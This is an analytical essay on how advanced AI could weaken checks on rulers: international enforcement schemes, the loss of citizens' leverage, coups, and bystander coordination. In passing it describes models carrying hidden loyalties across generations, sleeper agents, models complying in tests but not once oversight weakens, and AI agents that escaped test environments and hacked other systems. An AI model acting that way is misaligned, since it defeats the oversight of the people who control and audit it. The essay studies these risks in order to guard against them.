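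Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a single company or government, because the other members could resist one that turned authoritarian. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the original agreement for the satellite organization Intelsat did, and its members would then negotiate a new one. Larger countries would have more votes, but each country's number would be fixed in advance so that none could take control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. Giving every country one vote would leave each of about 100 small states with at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

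Forethought would leave authoritarian states out of the coalition but offer them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It defends this partly by arguing that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold increase. But stopping short of that last increase would leave more than 7 billion people unrepresented, and a dominant coalition could exploit them most easily.

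The coalition might also provoke the conflict it is meant to avoid. Forethought acknowledges that excluded states might steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. To Beijing, a project of American allies that controlled the chip supply would look much like an American bid for dominance. Inside the coalition, a member that had most of the votes and hosted all the data centers could ignore the rest. To prevent this, the others would need to hold something the project couldn't do without, such as the Dutch lithography machines or a share in approving training runs.

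### What exists in December 2026

Existing arrangements are far weaker than any of these designs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord as a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for their controls are due a month later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering making the accord legally binding. Until it does, a company that breaks its promises risks mainly embarrassment and the government's displeasure. An honest auditor might discover that a company had trained its AI to serve its chief executive, but the government itself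 has made no commitments under the accord.

The United States and China have even weaker arrangements. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if a company's AI escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese network. In November, the US Treasury secretary said that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), so neither country can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

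The European Union has legal power over AI companies, but only those that want to do business there. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €50 billion in revenue could owe €1.5 billion. The leading developers could pay that, so losing the European market is the stronger threat. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research.

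The EU AI Act restricts some abuses by European governments. It bans social scoring, for example, and limits police use of live facial recognition. But it exempts military and national security uses, where a government that wanted to oppress people would probably use its most powerful systems.

| Arrangement | Who could punish whom | Would it cover a power's abuse of its own people? |
|---|---|---|
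| Sabotage threats | States with strong cyber or missile forces could punish each other and anyone weaker | No, unless the abuse was part of a bid for dominance |
| Treaty with inspectors | Members could resume their own AI development or cut off a violator's chips | Only if members banned such uses, which inspectors could rarely see |
| Chips that enforce rules | Approving states could jointly block anyone's training runs | Hardly, since each approver could veto rules against itself |
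| Joint project | Members could outvote each other and deny outsiders access | Partly, if members acted against one that turned authoritarian |
| White House accord | Nobody, unless Washington makes it binding | No |
| US-China dialogue | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act | The Commission can fine companies or restrict their sales in the EU | Partly, within the EU and outside national security |

Domestic oppression is the hardest abuse for any of these arrangements to stop. Even chips that enforce rules inside the offending country would struggle to prevent it, because whether a computation is oppressive depends mostly on what someone does with the result. For example, a program that finds a lost child in a crowd can also find a dissident.

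### Whether the chance for restraint is closing

Governments that see no need for limits today may want them only when it is too late to impose them. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that could take away that option and describes five as almost impossible to reverse. The five are better algorithms, new methods that need far less compute, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

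Once such a model existed, treaty inspectors could no longer watch only the largest data centers and would have to watch very small ones too. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but someone with a copy can run it on a few. The files take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone.

Nobody knows how quickly better algorithms will reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that they cut it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, the compute needed halves about every eight months. At the faster rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3 in two years. A treaty built around large data centers could last for years at the slower rate but would soon be useless at the faster one.

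The paper recommends that governments track chips, develop ways to monitor them, keep chipmaking in a few countries, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, rather than stop AI development now. These measures cost much less than a halt, but they would make weaker countries more dependent on the few that own the data centers. Putting monitored data centers in the weaker countries would be a better compromise, because inspectors could still find the chips and a foreign supplier could not switch them off as easily.

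Because there is no clear point of no return, the case for acting early would seem equally urgent in any year. It is a good reason to take precautions that require small sacrifices, but a weaker reason to make large ones. The paper also classifies governments' refusal to allow inspections and their unwillingness to enforce rules as reversible. A frightening accident could change leaders' minds within weeks, but nobody could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied.

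### When the enforcer is the danger

An enforcer strong enough to stop a major power from misusing AI could misuse that strength. A government that could switch off a rival's chips to prevent an attack could also do it to win a trade dispute. Requiring more powers to agree reduces this danger but makes justified penalties harder to impose.

Suppose three powers control the enforcement system. Each has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive penalty and a 20 percent chance of opposing a justified one, independently of the others.

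| Powers that must agree | Chance that an abusive penalty passes | Chance that a justified penalty fails |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Two | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.1% | 48.8% |

The three powers in this example are not really independent, so requiring two of them to agree is a less sensible compromise than it looks. Two of them may have a lasting interest in weakening the third. A power accused of cheating will also always vote against its own punishment, so no offender can be punished if all three must agree. If the accused loses its vote and both of the others must agree, a justified penalty fails 36 percent of the time and an abusive one passes 1 percent of the time. But that protects an innocent power only if the other two are not allied against it.

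Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments put the controls only in specialized AI chips, never in people's phones. They also suggest that small groups of chips always be able to run any program, much as a bill of rights protects some freedoms from any majority. If chips needed a license to operate, a license from any one of several major states would be enough, so shutting someone down would require all of those states to agree. A dissident group could then keep a modest AI system running even if its own government objected, provided it could get the chips.

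These safeguards offer less protection against the people who run the most advanced systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers extraordinary power at home, and that racing would make this worse by encouraging secrecy. A joint project divides control of that power among governments but still concentrates the power in one place. An agreement among separate projects leaves each government with the means to resist the others, but enforcement is slower and less certain.

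## Whether rulers will still need people's cooperation

A government that uses AI against its own people may not break any agreement with its rivals, and other countries may see little reason to intervene. Any restraint then has to come from inside the country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their decisions, and those people could refuse. AI that can do their work would weaken this restraint, even if power were evenly balanced between countries.

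### How refusal restrains a ruler

States depend on their citizens for labor, taxes and military service, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others remove the ruler. Officials can leak files or delay their work. Workers can strike, and taxpayers can hide their income. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its secret police. Usually nobody has to refuse, because a ruler who expects resistance doesn't give the order. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers also gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

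If an unlawful order has to pass through ten officials, each with an independent 20 percent chance of blocking or exposing it, the order gets through about 11 percent of the time. If AI that always obeys replaces seven of the officials, the order gets through about 51 percent of the time.

Suppose ten copies of one AI model replaced all ten officials, and the model had a 20 percent chance of refusing. The order would get through about 80 percent of the time, because identical copies would mostly give the same answer. Copies of a model that almost always refused would block nearly every such order. The training of a single model would then matter as much as the separate judgments of many people did before.

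Real officials and soldiers aren't independent either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, says that soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Once an army believes a coup has succeeded, few soldiers will risk their lives to oppose it. And many regimes have found enough people willing to commit mass murder. The need for cooperation limits what rulers can do and for how long, but it has never guaranteed decent government.

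### What a ruler buys, and for whom

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow built *selectorate theory* around the number of people a leader has to please. The *selectorate* is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group whose support keeps the leader in power. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* gives the central prediction that leaders with a large winning coalition concentrate on effective public policy, while leaders with a small one give private rewards to their supporters.

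Suppose a leader has $10 billion a year to spend on public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone, and on private rewards, which go only to supporters. Each 1 percent rise in spending on public goods is worth $10 to every resident. If the leader needs a million supporters and already spends $1 billion on public goods, spending another $10 million on them is worth $10 to each supporter, the same as handing out that money in cash. Public goods are the cheaper way to please supporters until spending on them reaches $1 billion, after which cash is cheaper. The leader therefore does best to spend $1,000 on public goods for each supporter needed.

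| Supporters needed | Spending on public goods | Private rewards per supporter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $5 billion | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $9,000 |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $99,000 |
| 1,000 | $1 million | about $10 million |

The leader may not have to pay supporters this much. If a challenger would pick new supporters at random from a selectorate of 5 million, a deserter has a 2 percent chance of a place in the next coalition if coalitions have 100,000 members, and a 50 percent chance if they have 2.5 million. Members of a small coalition therefore have more to lose by deserting, so the leader can pay them less and still keep their support.

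Other political scientists have challenged some of the theory's statistical tests. Its proponents have accepted part of the criticism but maintain that the size of the winning coalition predicts how leaders spend.

AI could shrink the winning coalition, the group whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, without any change to the constitution. An autocrat needs soldiers and police because the regime falls when they stop obeying, but would need far fewer of them if machines did their work. An elected president also needs votes, but one who loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to serve a president who stayed, and AI could replace them too.

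### Income that needs no taxpayers

Oil-funded governments show what can happen when a ruler needs less from the population. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how leaders respond to a threat of revolution. A leader can appease people with more public goods, or restrict the goods that help people organize, such as freedom of assembly and information. Governments whose income required little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to restrict these freedoms, while governments without such income were more likely to make concessions.

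The essay series *The Intelligence Curse* extends this to AI. States and companies that earn most of their money from AI would gain little by investing in people, much as some oil states neglect their citizens. A tax strike shows how much leverage people could lose. If taxes on ordinary people supply 60 percent of a government's revenue, a fifth of them refusing to pay costs it 12 percent of its income. If those taxes supply 5 percent, the same strike costs it 1 percent.

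Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one, so oil does not ruin every country that has it. One reader of the essays objected that the usual contrast between Norway and the Congo proves little, because the two countries differ in many other ways. This objection weakens the claim that unearned income alone corrupts a state. But Norway's government still needs human soldiers, officials and workers. Oil removed only part of its dependence on them, and AI could remove much more.

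A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would still depend on those companies. Unless the government took them over, they could threaten to move or demand favors. This would discourage a ruler from acting against the companies' interests, but the companies may not mind if the government mistreats everyone else.

### A sudden seizure of power

Between 1950 and 2010, officers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups. Some needed only a few battalions, because those troops could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Forethought argues that AI better than the top human experts could let one person attempt a coup with no human supporters.

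A ruler could stop needing people's cooperation if an AI workforce openly obeyed the head of an institution. In one scenario, which begins without any plot, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The developer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, which sounds reasonable because the head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces. But nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would carry out some illegal orders.

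A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could also tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, until one controls military equipment. By the time the army tested what it bought, the hidden loyalty might be several generations old. Researchers have already trained *sleeper agents*, models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover in 2025, but expected it to become harder to find as AI improved.

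A small group could also keep the best AI for itself. Forethought estimates that an AI company could run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain. A few people with sole use of that workforce could hack an army's robots or design new weapons, and no employee would be able to report them. They might also use it to find legal loopholes or to prosecute opponents under laws that a government rarely has the staff to enforce.

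These routes would probably not become available at the same time. AI is already very good at hacking and legal research, while an army of robots also needs factories and reliable machines. A leader who uses AI to weaken courts and elections is therefore a more immediate danger than one who sends robots to surround the parliament.

Several developers at a similar level would make most of these plots harder. They could check one another's models for hidden loyalties, and no executive would have the only strong AI in the country. Forethought therefore advises against merging AI development into one national project unless this is needed to reduce other risks. A balance between the United States and China would not have the same effect, because each could have a single national project, and their rivalry would give both governments a reason to create one.

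### A slow loss of leverage

Kulveit and colleagues describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose their influence without anyone plotting against them. Companies replace workers because AI costs less. Governments automate their offices because AI works around the clock, applies rules consistently and does not build a rival power base. Crime and petty corruption might fall, and elections would continue. But people who pay little tax and do little of the state's work have little cooperation to withhold, and a government with AI surveillance could break up a protest before it grew.

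Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live comfortably but lose influence, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to secure basic needs or freedoms. People are harder to mobilize against disempowerment when they still live comfortably.

A coup has identifiable leaders and happens at a particular time, so courts, generals and crowds know what to resist. It may also require automating only part of the army. Rulers can gradually stop needing people's cooperation only if AI is used in most of the economy and the state, but people then have no obvious moment to object. This gradual change also makes a later coup easier to sustain, because a general strike can't bring down a new ruler if machines do the work.

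*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence assume that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption may be wrong. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labor is about 60 percent. If AI cut wages sharply, companies would lose customers and politicians would lose elections while both still needed people. The resulting crisis might slow or reverse the process, though governments and AI companies could replace some of the lost demand by buying data centers, robots and weapons from one another.

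### How much human work is still needed

AI companies still need people, even though they automate their own work faster than almost anyone. By September 2026, AI was writing 91.3 percent of the code changes at Google DeepMind, according to figures from the company's safety report cited in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Only 11.9 percent went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. In the rest, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

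Anthropic reported in May that its model Claude had written 80 percent of the company's merged code (Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). METR later estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with development, with substantial uncertainty.

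These figures count tasks, not the people a ruler depends on. If AI lets each engineer steer five times as many changes, the company needs only a fifth as many engineers for the same output, even if a person still steers every change. The 88 percent figure is therefore compatible with a steep fall in the number of people who could refuse.

If AI does most of the work, the people still needed might each have more leverage, because the rest of the work can't be finished without them. If a tenth of the original work can't be sped up, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If the people who do that tenth walked out, the whole process would stop. But a ruler can bribe, screen or watch fifty people much more easily than five thousand.

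Comparable public data on armed forces and government offices do not seem to exist. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's role in policymaking, legal processes and security forces, which would help fill the gap. Headcount is a crude substitute. The United States still has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, so no president could impose martial law nationwide with machines alone. But a coup might need only a few thousand troops, and headcount does not measure whether AI could replace them.

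The clearest recent evidence from the military is its dependence on one AI supplier, Anthropic. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration barred the company from federal contracts in February 2026 because it would not loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-July, the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by September 1, but within a month it let them disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model throughout, and senior officials there argued that without it, finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder.

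By September, the Pentagon's technology chief was reporting that 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), though he had an interest in making the switch look easy. In late October, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement.

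Anthropic's refusal created difficulties for the government, somewhat as a refusal by skilled officers would. But the Pentagon made deals with other AI companies that appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a federal judge called the action against Anthropic retaliation. The ruling protects a company that refuses, but the government can still buy from one that agrees.

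### Rivalry as a reason to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to speed up automation, because a country that relies on people for defense, regulation or economic development could fall behind one that gives more power to AI. In the past, competition led many of the states that Tilly studied to treat their people better, because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. But competition pushes states toward whatever makes them strong, so it could harm citizens once machines do the work better than people.

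Rivalry with other countries is a strong reason for automating air defense and network security, but a poor one for automating riot police or judges. A missile crew that takes a minute to approve a shot cannot stop a missile that arrives in thirty seconds, whereas a police commander who thinks for a minute before using force on a crowd does not weaken the country against its rivals.

Military competition between countries can also affect domestic government indirectly. If a country that spends 3 percent of its GDP on defense saved 2 percent of GDP by automating government offices, it could use the savings to raise its defense budget by two-thirds. Its rivals would then be under pressure to do the same. An army can also take armed drones built for a foreign war and use them against people at home.

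The American evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim that rivalry speeds up automation. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) describes the Pentagon spending tens of billions of dollars to adopt new technology rapidly, and warns that this endangers civil liberties without better safeguards. The administration wanted Anthropic out of government but made an exception for the National Security Agency, keeping the company's model for the work in which losing it would have hurt most. Where a model is that valuable, rivalry strengthens both the government's wish for AI and the bargaining position of a supplier that refuses some uses.

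Powers could ease the pressure to automate by agreeing to keep people involved in certain decisions, though the American and Chinese leaders' reported understanding on military AI produced no written agreement. Such a deal would be hard to check because outside observers can't easily tell whether the officer at a console decides anything.

### Somewhere else to go

When there are several powers, people who dislike one ruler may also be able to move to a country under another. Emigration has frightened governments before. By 1961, East Germany had lost roughly a sixth of its population, including many of its young and skilled workers. Those who left gained freedom, but the government then built the Berlin Wall to stop others from leaving.

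Emigration restrains a ruler only if the ruler wants people to stay. A worker who pays $20,000 a year in taxes and uses $12,000 worth of public services brings the government a net $8,000, so it has a reason to keep that worker content. If AI takes over most of the work and the same person pays only $5,000, the government saves $7,000 a year when that person leaves, and the ruler might be glad to see critics go.

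Other countries may not want the workers a ruler no longer needs. Governments admit many migrants for their work, and would have less reason to do so if AI did that work. The few people who can still advance AI would be welcome almost anywhere, so a ruler who needs them has to treat them well, but farmers and nurses would not have that protection.

People may get more help from rival powers without leaving home. A dissident who distrusts the national AI could run a foreign open-weight model on a private computer to translate banned reports or find legal advice. The model would not send the conversation to the government, though it might reflect its developer's biases. A government could block downloads or punish possession, but it would have more trouble removing copies that people already had.

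Competition among powers can give individuals a refuge and a source of independent tools, but it doesn't restore the leverage they had as workers and soldiers. The threat of emigration weakens as AI replaces people in those roles and rulers need them less.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse some orders, as people sometimes do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, meaning systems that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts, to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before governments give agents official power, they verify that the agents will obey the law even when told to break it. Such agents could be more dependable than people, because nobody can threaten their families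 or dismiss them from a job they need.

Some developers have begun to write similar rules. In the constitution it published in January 2026 for its general-purpose Claude models, Anthropic instructs them to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Models built for specialized uses may follow different rules, and an army would probably want a specialized model.

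An AI's obedience to the law is a weak protection against a ruler who makes the law. If a legislature legalizes mass surveillance, a law-following AI will carry it out, while some human officials would refuse. Forethought adds that in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is legal. Some preparations for a coup, such as planting a hidden loyalty in a model, may not be crimes, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. A rule against illegitimate seizures of power covers more cases, but the AI then has to judge what is legitimate, and an army may not trust it to do so in a war.

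It may also be technically difficult to make AI systems follow the law reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds that the law could place duties on AI systems, since it already does so for some entities that are not full legal persons. Hernandez Delgado is less confident that training can keep AI systems obeying the law, because a system might comply during tests and stop when oversight weakens.

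The people who train the models are best placed to remove the rule, though anyone with the weights of an open model can retrain it to obey. A chief executive with access to a version without safeguards could use that one instead. Forethought therefore wants security strong enough to stop senior executives, logs that several people review, and outside audits for hidden loyalties.

Forethought also argues that a government can't unilaterally change a supplier's terms of service. The US government's dispute with Anthropic supports this, but it also shows that the terms achieve little if other suppliers offer looser ones. The Pentagon's technology chief objects that one private company should not set the policies of the American military. This objection is fair even if the company's rules are good, because voters can't remove its executives. A law that held every supplier to the same limits would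 address the objection and also prevent the government from switching to a supplier with looser terms.

### People in the chain of command

Anthropic asked the Pentagon to keep a person in the *kill chain*, the sequence of decisions that leads to a lethal strike. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) presents this as partial protection for democracy. A person who has to approve a strike can refuse, but an operator who approves 600 targets in a ten-hour shift has one minute for each and will mostly confirm whatever the computer recommends.

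The number of people who must approve an order matters as much as whether anyone must. A rule requiring a human decision would not stop a coup if the decision belonged to one loyal officer who approved every order. Forethought suggests two better arrangements for autonomous weapons. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to persuade many subordinates. Alternatively, large groups of weapons could require approval from several people before acting, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders.

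More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would deal with any uprising, as they do now. This is probably the best of the military proposals for a world of rival powers, because soldiers could still refuse orders where a ruler is most likely to abuse force, and the country would be little weaker against a foreign enemy. A switch that can shut the weapons down without relying on the AI's own judgment would help enforce the ban, provided the ruler is not the only person who controls it.

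The legislature would have to write such limits into law. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* proposes using the 2027 annual defense act, which would bind the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. A later Congress could repeal the limits, and a president might ignore them in an emergency. Soldiers could then still resist, but only if the army had kept enough of them, with weapons that work without the AI.

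### Several suppliers

Buying AI from several developers guards against hidden loyalties. If a government buys all its military AI from one developer, and there is a 5 percent chance that the developer planted a hidden loyalty, the government has a 5 percent chance of losing control of all of it at once. With four equal suppliers, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least two are compromised is only about 1.4 percent.

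However, the chance that at least one of the four is compromised rises to about 18.5 percent, and a quarter of an army's machines is much more than a few battalions. Having several suppliers helps only if the uncompromised machines, or human soldiers, would fight the compromised ones. The suppliers must also be independent in practice. If they all use one laboratory's AI to design their weapons, that laboratory could plant the same loyalty in every product.

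*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of Pentagon contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's contract later collapsed in the dispute over its limits. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one executive to take over the armed forces, which protects the state from a disloyal company. But it also let the Pentagon turn to other companies when Anthropic refused, so the public is less protected from the state unless all the suppliers are bound by the same limits.

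The government can end this arrangement by favoring one developer or by merging the developers into a national project. Competition could also end it if one company got so far ahead that no other company's models were good enough.

### A share of the income from AI

People who can no longer earn much from their work could receive part of the income from AI, through taxes on AI companies or shares in them. This income would let them buy what they need, and could also fund newspapers, lawyers and opposition parties, which all need money that the ruler doesn't control.

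A government could tax AI companies and send everyone a check, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens who live on state payments no longer have economic leverage over the government, while the government gains leverage over them. It could stop a critic's payments, or threaten to stop a whole region's before an election.

Shares in citizens' own names would be safer than a government benefit, because the government would have to confiscate property instead of withholding payments, but how much safer depends on the strength of the courts. Owners who don't run the companies also can't go on strike, and millions of small shareholders will find it hard to act together against a chief executive.

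Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the program is one of the most popular in the state. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the payment, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote against him at the next election, but people who depended on AI income would have no such remedy under a ruler who no longer feared elections, strikes or mutinies.

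## Whether capable rivals would act against abuse

A ruler who no longer depends on the people may still have to consider how other powers will respond. Those powers could have good defenses, plenty of compute and clear evidence of the abuse, and still decide that stopping it isn't worth the sacrifice. They might wait for another power to act, make a deal with the abuser, or share in what is taken from the victim.

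### Waiting for someone else to pay

Suppose one power uses its AI to extort a small country, and the others could stop it by cutting off trade. All of them would be safer if extortion failed, but each would rather keep trading while the others stop. States that share the cost of a common defense have the same problem, which *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) describes with a simple repeated game.

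Each of *n* states either contributes 1 unit or holds back. Each contribution produces *β* units of benefit, which all the states share equally. If *β* is 1.5 and there are four states, a state gets back only 0.375 units from its own contribution, so it does better by holding back. But if all four contribute, each receives 1.5 units and ends up 0.5 units better off than if none had.

The states can keep one another contributing by threatening to stop for good once anyone holds back. As in a self-enforcing treaty, the threat works only if *δ*, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, is at least

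(*n* − *β*)/[*β*(*n* − 1)].

When *β* is 1.5, two states need a *δ* of 0.33 and ten need 0.63. States in larger groups must be more patient because each state's own contribution has less effect on what it receives.

A state will act alone if its own share of the benefit outweighs the burden of acting. The United States, for example, has reason to protect Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, whatever Europe does.

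### Collusion

A small number of powers can more easily act together, whether to resist abuse or to exploit outsiders. Suppose *n* powers are the only suppliers of frontier AI and could together extract $100 billion a year from the countries that depend on them. A power that undercuts the others takes the whole $100 billion for one year, but then the cartel collapses and competition eliminates the profit. Staying in the cartel earns each power $100 billion divided by *n* every year, so the cartel holds if the discount factor *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

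| Number of powers | *δ* needed to resist together (*β* = 1.5) | *δ* needed to keep a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

If every power had a *δ* of 0.7, a group of any size could sustain joint resistance, but a cartel of more than three could not last. This is a reason to want a fourth or fifth power, though not a very secure one. With *β* at 1.2, four powers would need a *δ* of 0.78 to resist together, and a cartel would be slightly easier to sustain than joint resistance. The arithmetic also shows only which arrangements could last, and two patient powers could sustain either joint resistance or a cartel.

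Governments can collude over oppression even more easily. Two governments that agree to ignore how each treats its own people have little to gain by breaking the agreement, since neither loses much from the other's abuses. They don't need inspectors or much patience, and they may not even need to discuss it.

### How a balance of power destroyed Poland

Rivals can also preserve the balance of power among themselves at a weaker country's expense. In the late 18th century the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, but it had a small army and a parliament that a single deputy could block. It lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria was ready to resist large Russian gains on the Danube. To avoid a wider war, Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take land from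 the Commonwealth instead. In 1772 they took almost a third of its territory.

If three powers each have a strength of 10 and one of them gains 3, the other two have reason to fight. If all three gain 3 from a fourth country, they are still evenly matched. The partition of Poland therefore succeeded by the standards of balancing, because no one neighbor took the whole country and the three did not go to war over it. Britain and France disliked the partition but did nothing to stop it.

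The Poles then tried to make their state harder to dominate. They signed a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the single-deputy veto. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 it joined Russia in taking more Polish land. After an uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

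AI powers would be more likely to divide customers than land. Washington and Beijing might agree to supply AI to separate groups of countries. A government that lost access to American models could then no longer turn to Chinese ones. Such a division would be harder to enforce than a border, because open-weight models would keep circulating and companies on both sides would want to sell everywhere. An agreement about chips would be more effective, since new chips come from few factories. Poland's experience after 1791 also suggests that if a country tries to escape by building its own compute, the powers may move against it before the new data centers are usable.

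### Buying off the bystander

Prussia's behavior in 1793 fits a more general model of why bystanders let abuse happen. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can abuse one group if the others stand by, so limits on the ruler last only when respecting them is in the ruler's own interest. Coordination is difficult because the groups' interests differ, and the ruler can widen these differences by sharing the proceeds of abuse with some groups.

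*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns payoffs to a version of this game. The ruler can take 6 from group A or group B. Half is wasted, leaving 3, and the ruler can give 1 of that to the other group. Resistance succeeds only if both groups join in, and each group that resists loses 1 even if resistance fails.

| What the ruler does | Payoffs if neither group resists | Payoffs if both resist |
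|---|---|---|
| Respects both groups | Ruler 6, A 8, B 8 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |
| Wrongs A and rewards B | Ruler 8, A 2, B 9 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |
| Wrongs both groups | Ruler 12, A 2, B 2 | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 |

Suppose the ruler wrongs A and rewards B. B gets 9 by doing nothing, whether or not A resists. Resisting would give B 7 if A also resists and 8 if A doesn't, so B does nothing. A can foresee this, so it also does nothing and gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by resisting alone. The ruler gets 8, compared with 6 for respecting everyone.

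A ruler who wrongs both groups gains more but takes a greater risk. Each group then gets 7 if both resist, 1 if it resists alone and 2 if it gives in. Resisting is worthwhile for a group that sees at least a one-in-six chance of the other joining. A greedy ruler may therefore unite an opposition that a more careful ruler would keep divided.

Suppose the game repeats, the groups will help each other only as long as neither has ever stood aside, and the ruler will wrong both once they stop helping. B can resist now for 7 and get 8 in every later round, or stand aside now for 9 and get 2 in every later round. Resisting is at least as good when the 6 B gains in each later round makes up for the 2 it gives up today, which requires a discount factor *δ* of only 0.25 or more.

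Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had repressed one party, the Whigs, with the support of another, the Tories. His successor, James II, lost that support by alienating the Tories as well, and leading members of both parties invited William of Orange to invade. The Declaration of Rights of 1689 then listed royal acts that both parties regarded as violations, whoever the victim was.

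### How bystanders behave in experiments

Cason and Mui also had students play the game for money, without using words like "ruler" or "victim". When the two responding players could not communicate, they jointly defeated attempts to divide them in only 7 to 14 percent of cases on average, depending on how long the same players stayed together. When they could privately signal whether they intended to resist, the averages rose to between 15 and 27 percent.

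Repeating the game helped less than the theory suggests, because rulers remembered who had resisted. Among the eight-round games in which the abuse persisted, Cason and Mui found nine in which only the rewarded player resisted in the first round. In eight of those, the ruler made that player the next victim. Rewarded players resisted more often when the experimenters hid their identity from the ruler between rounds.

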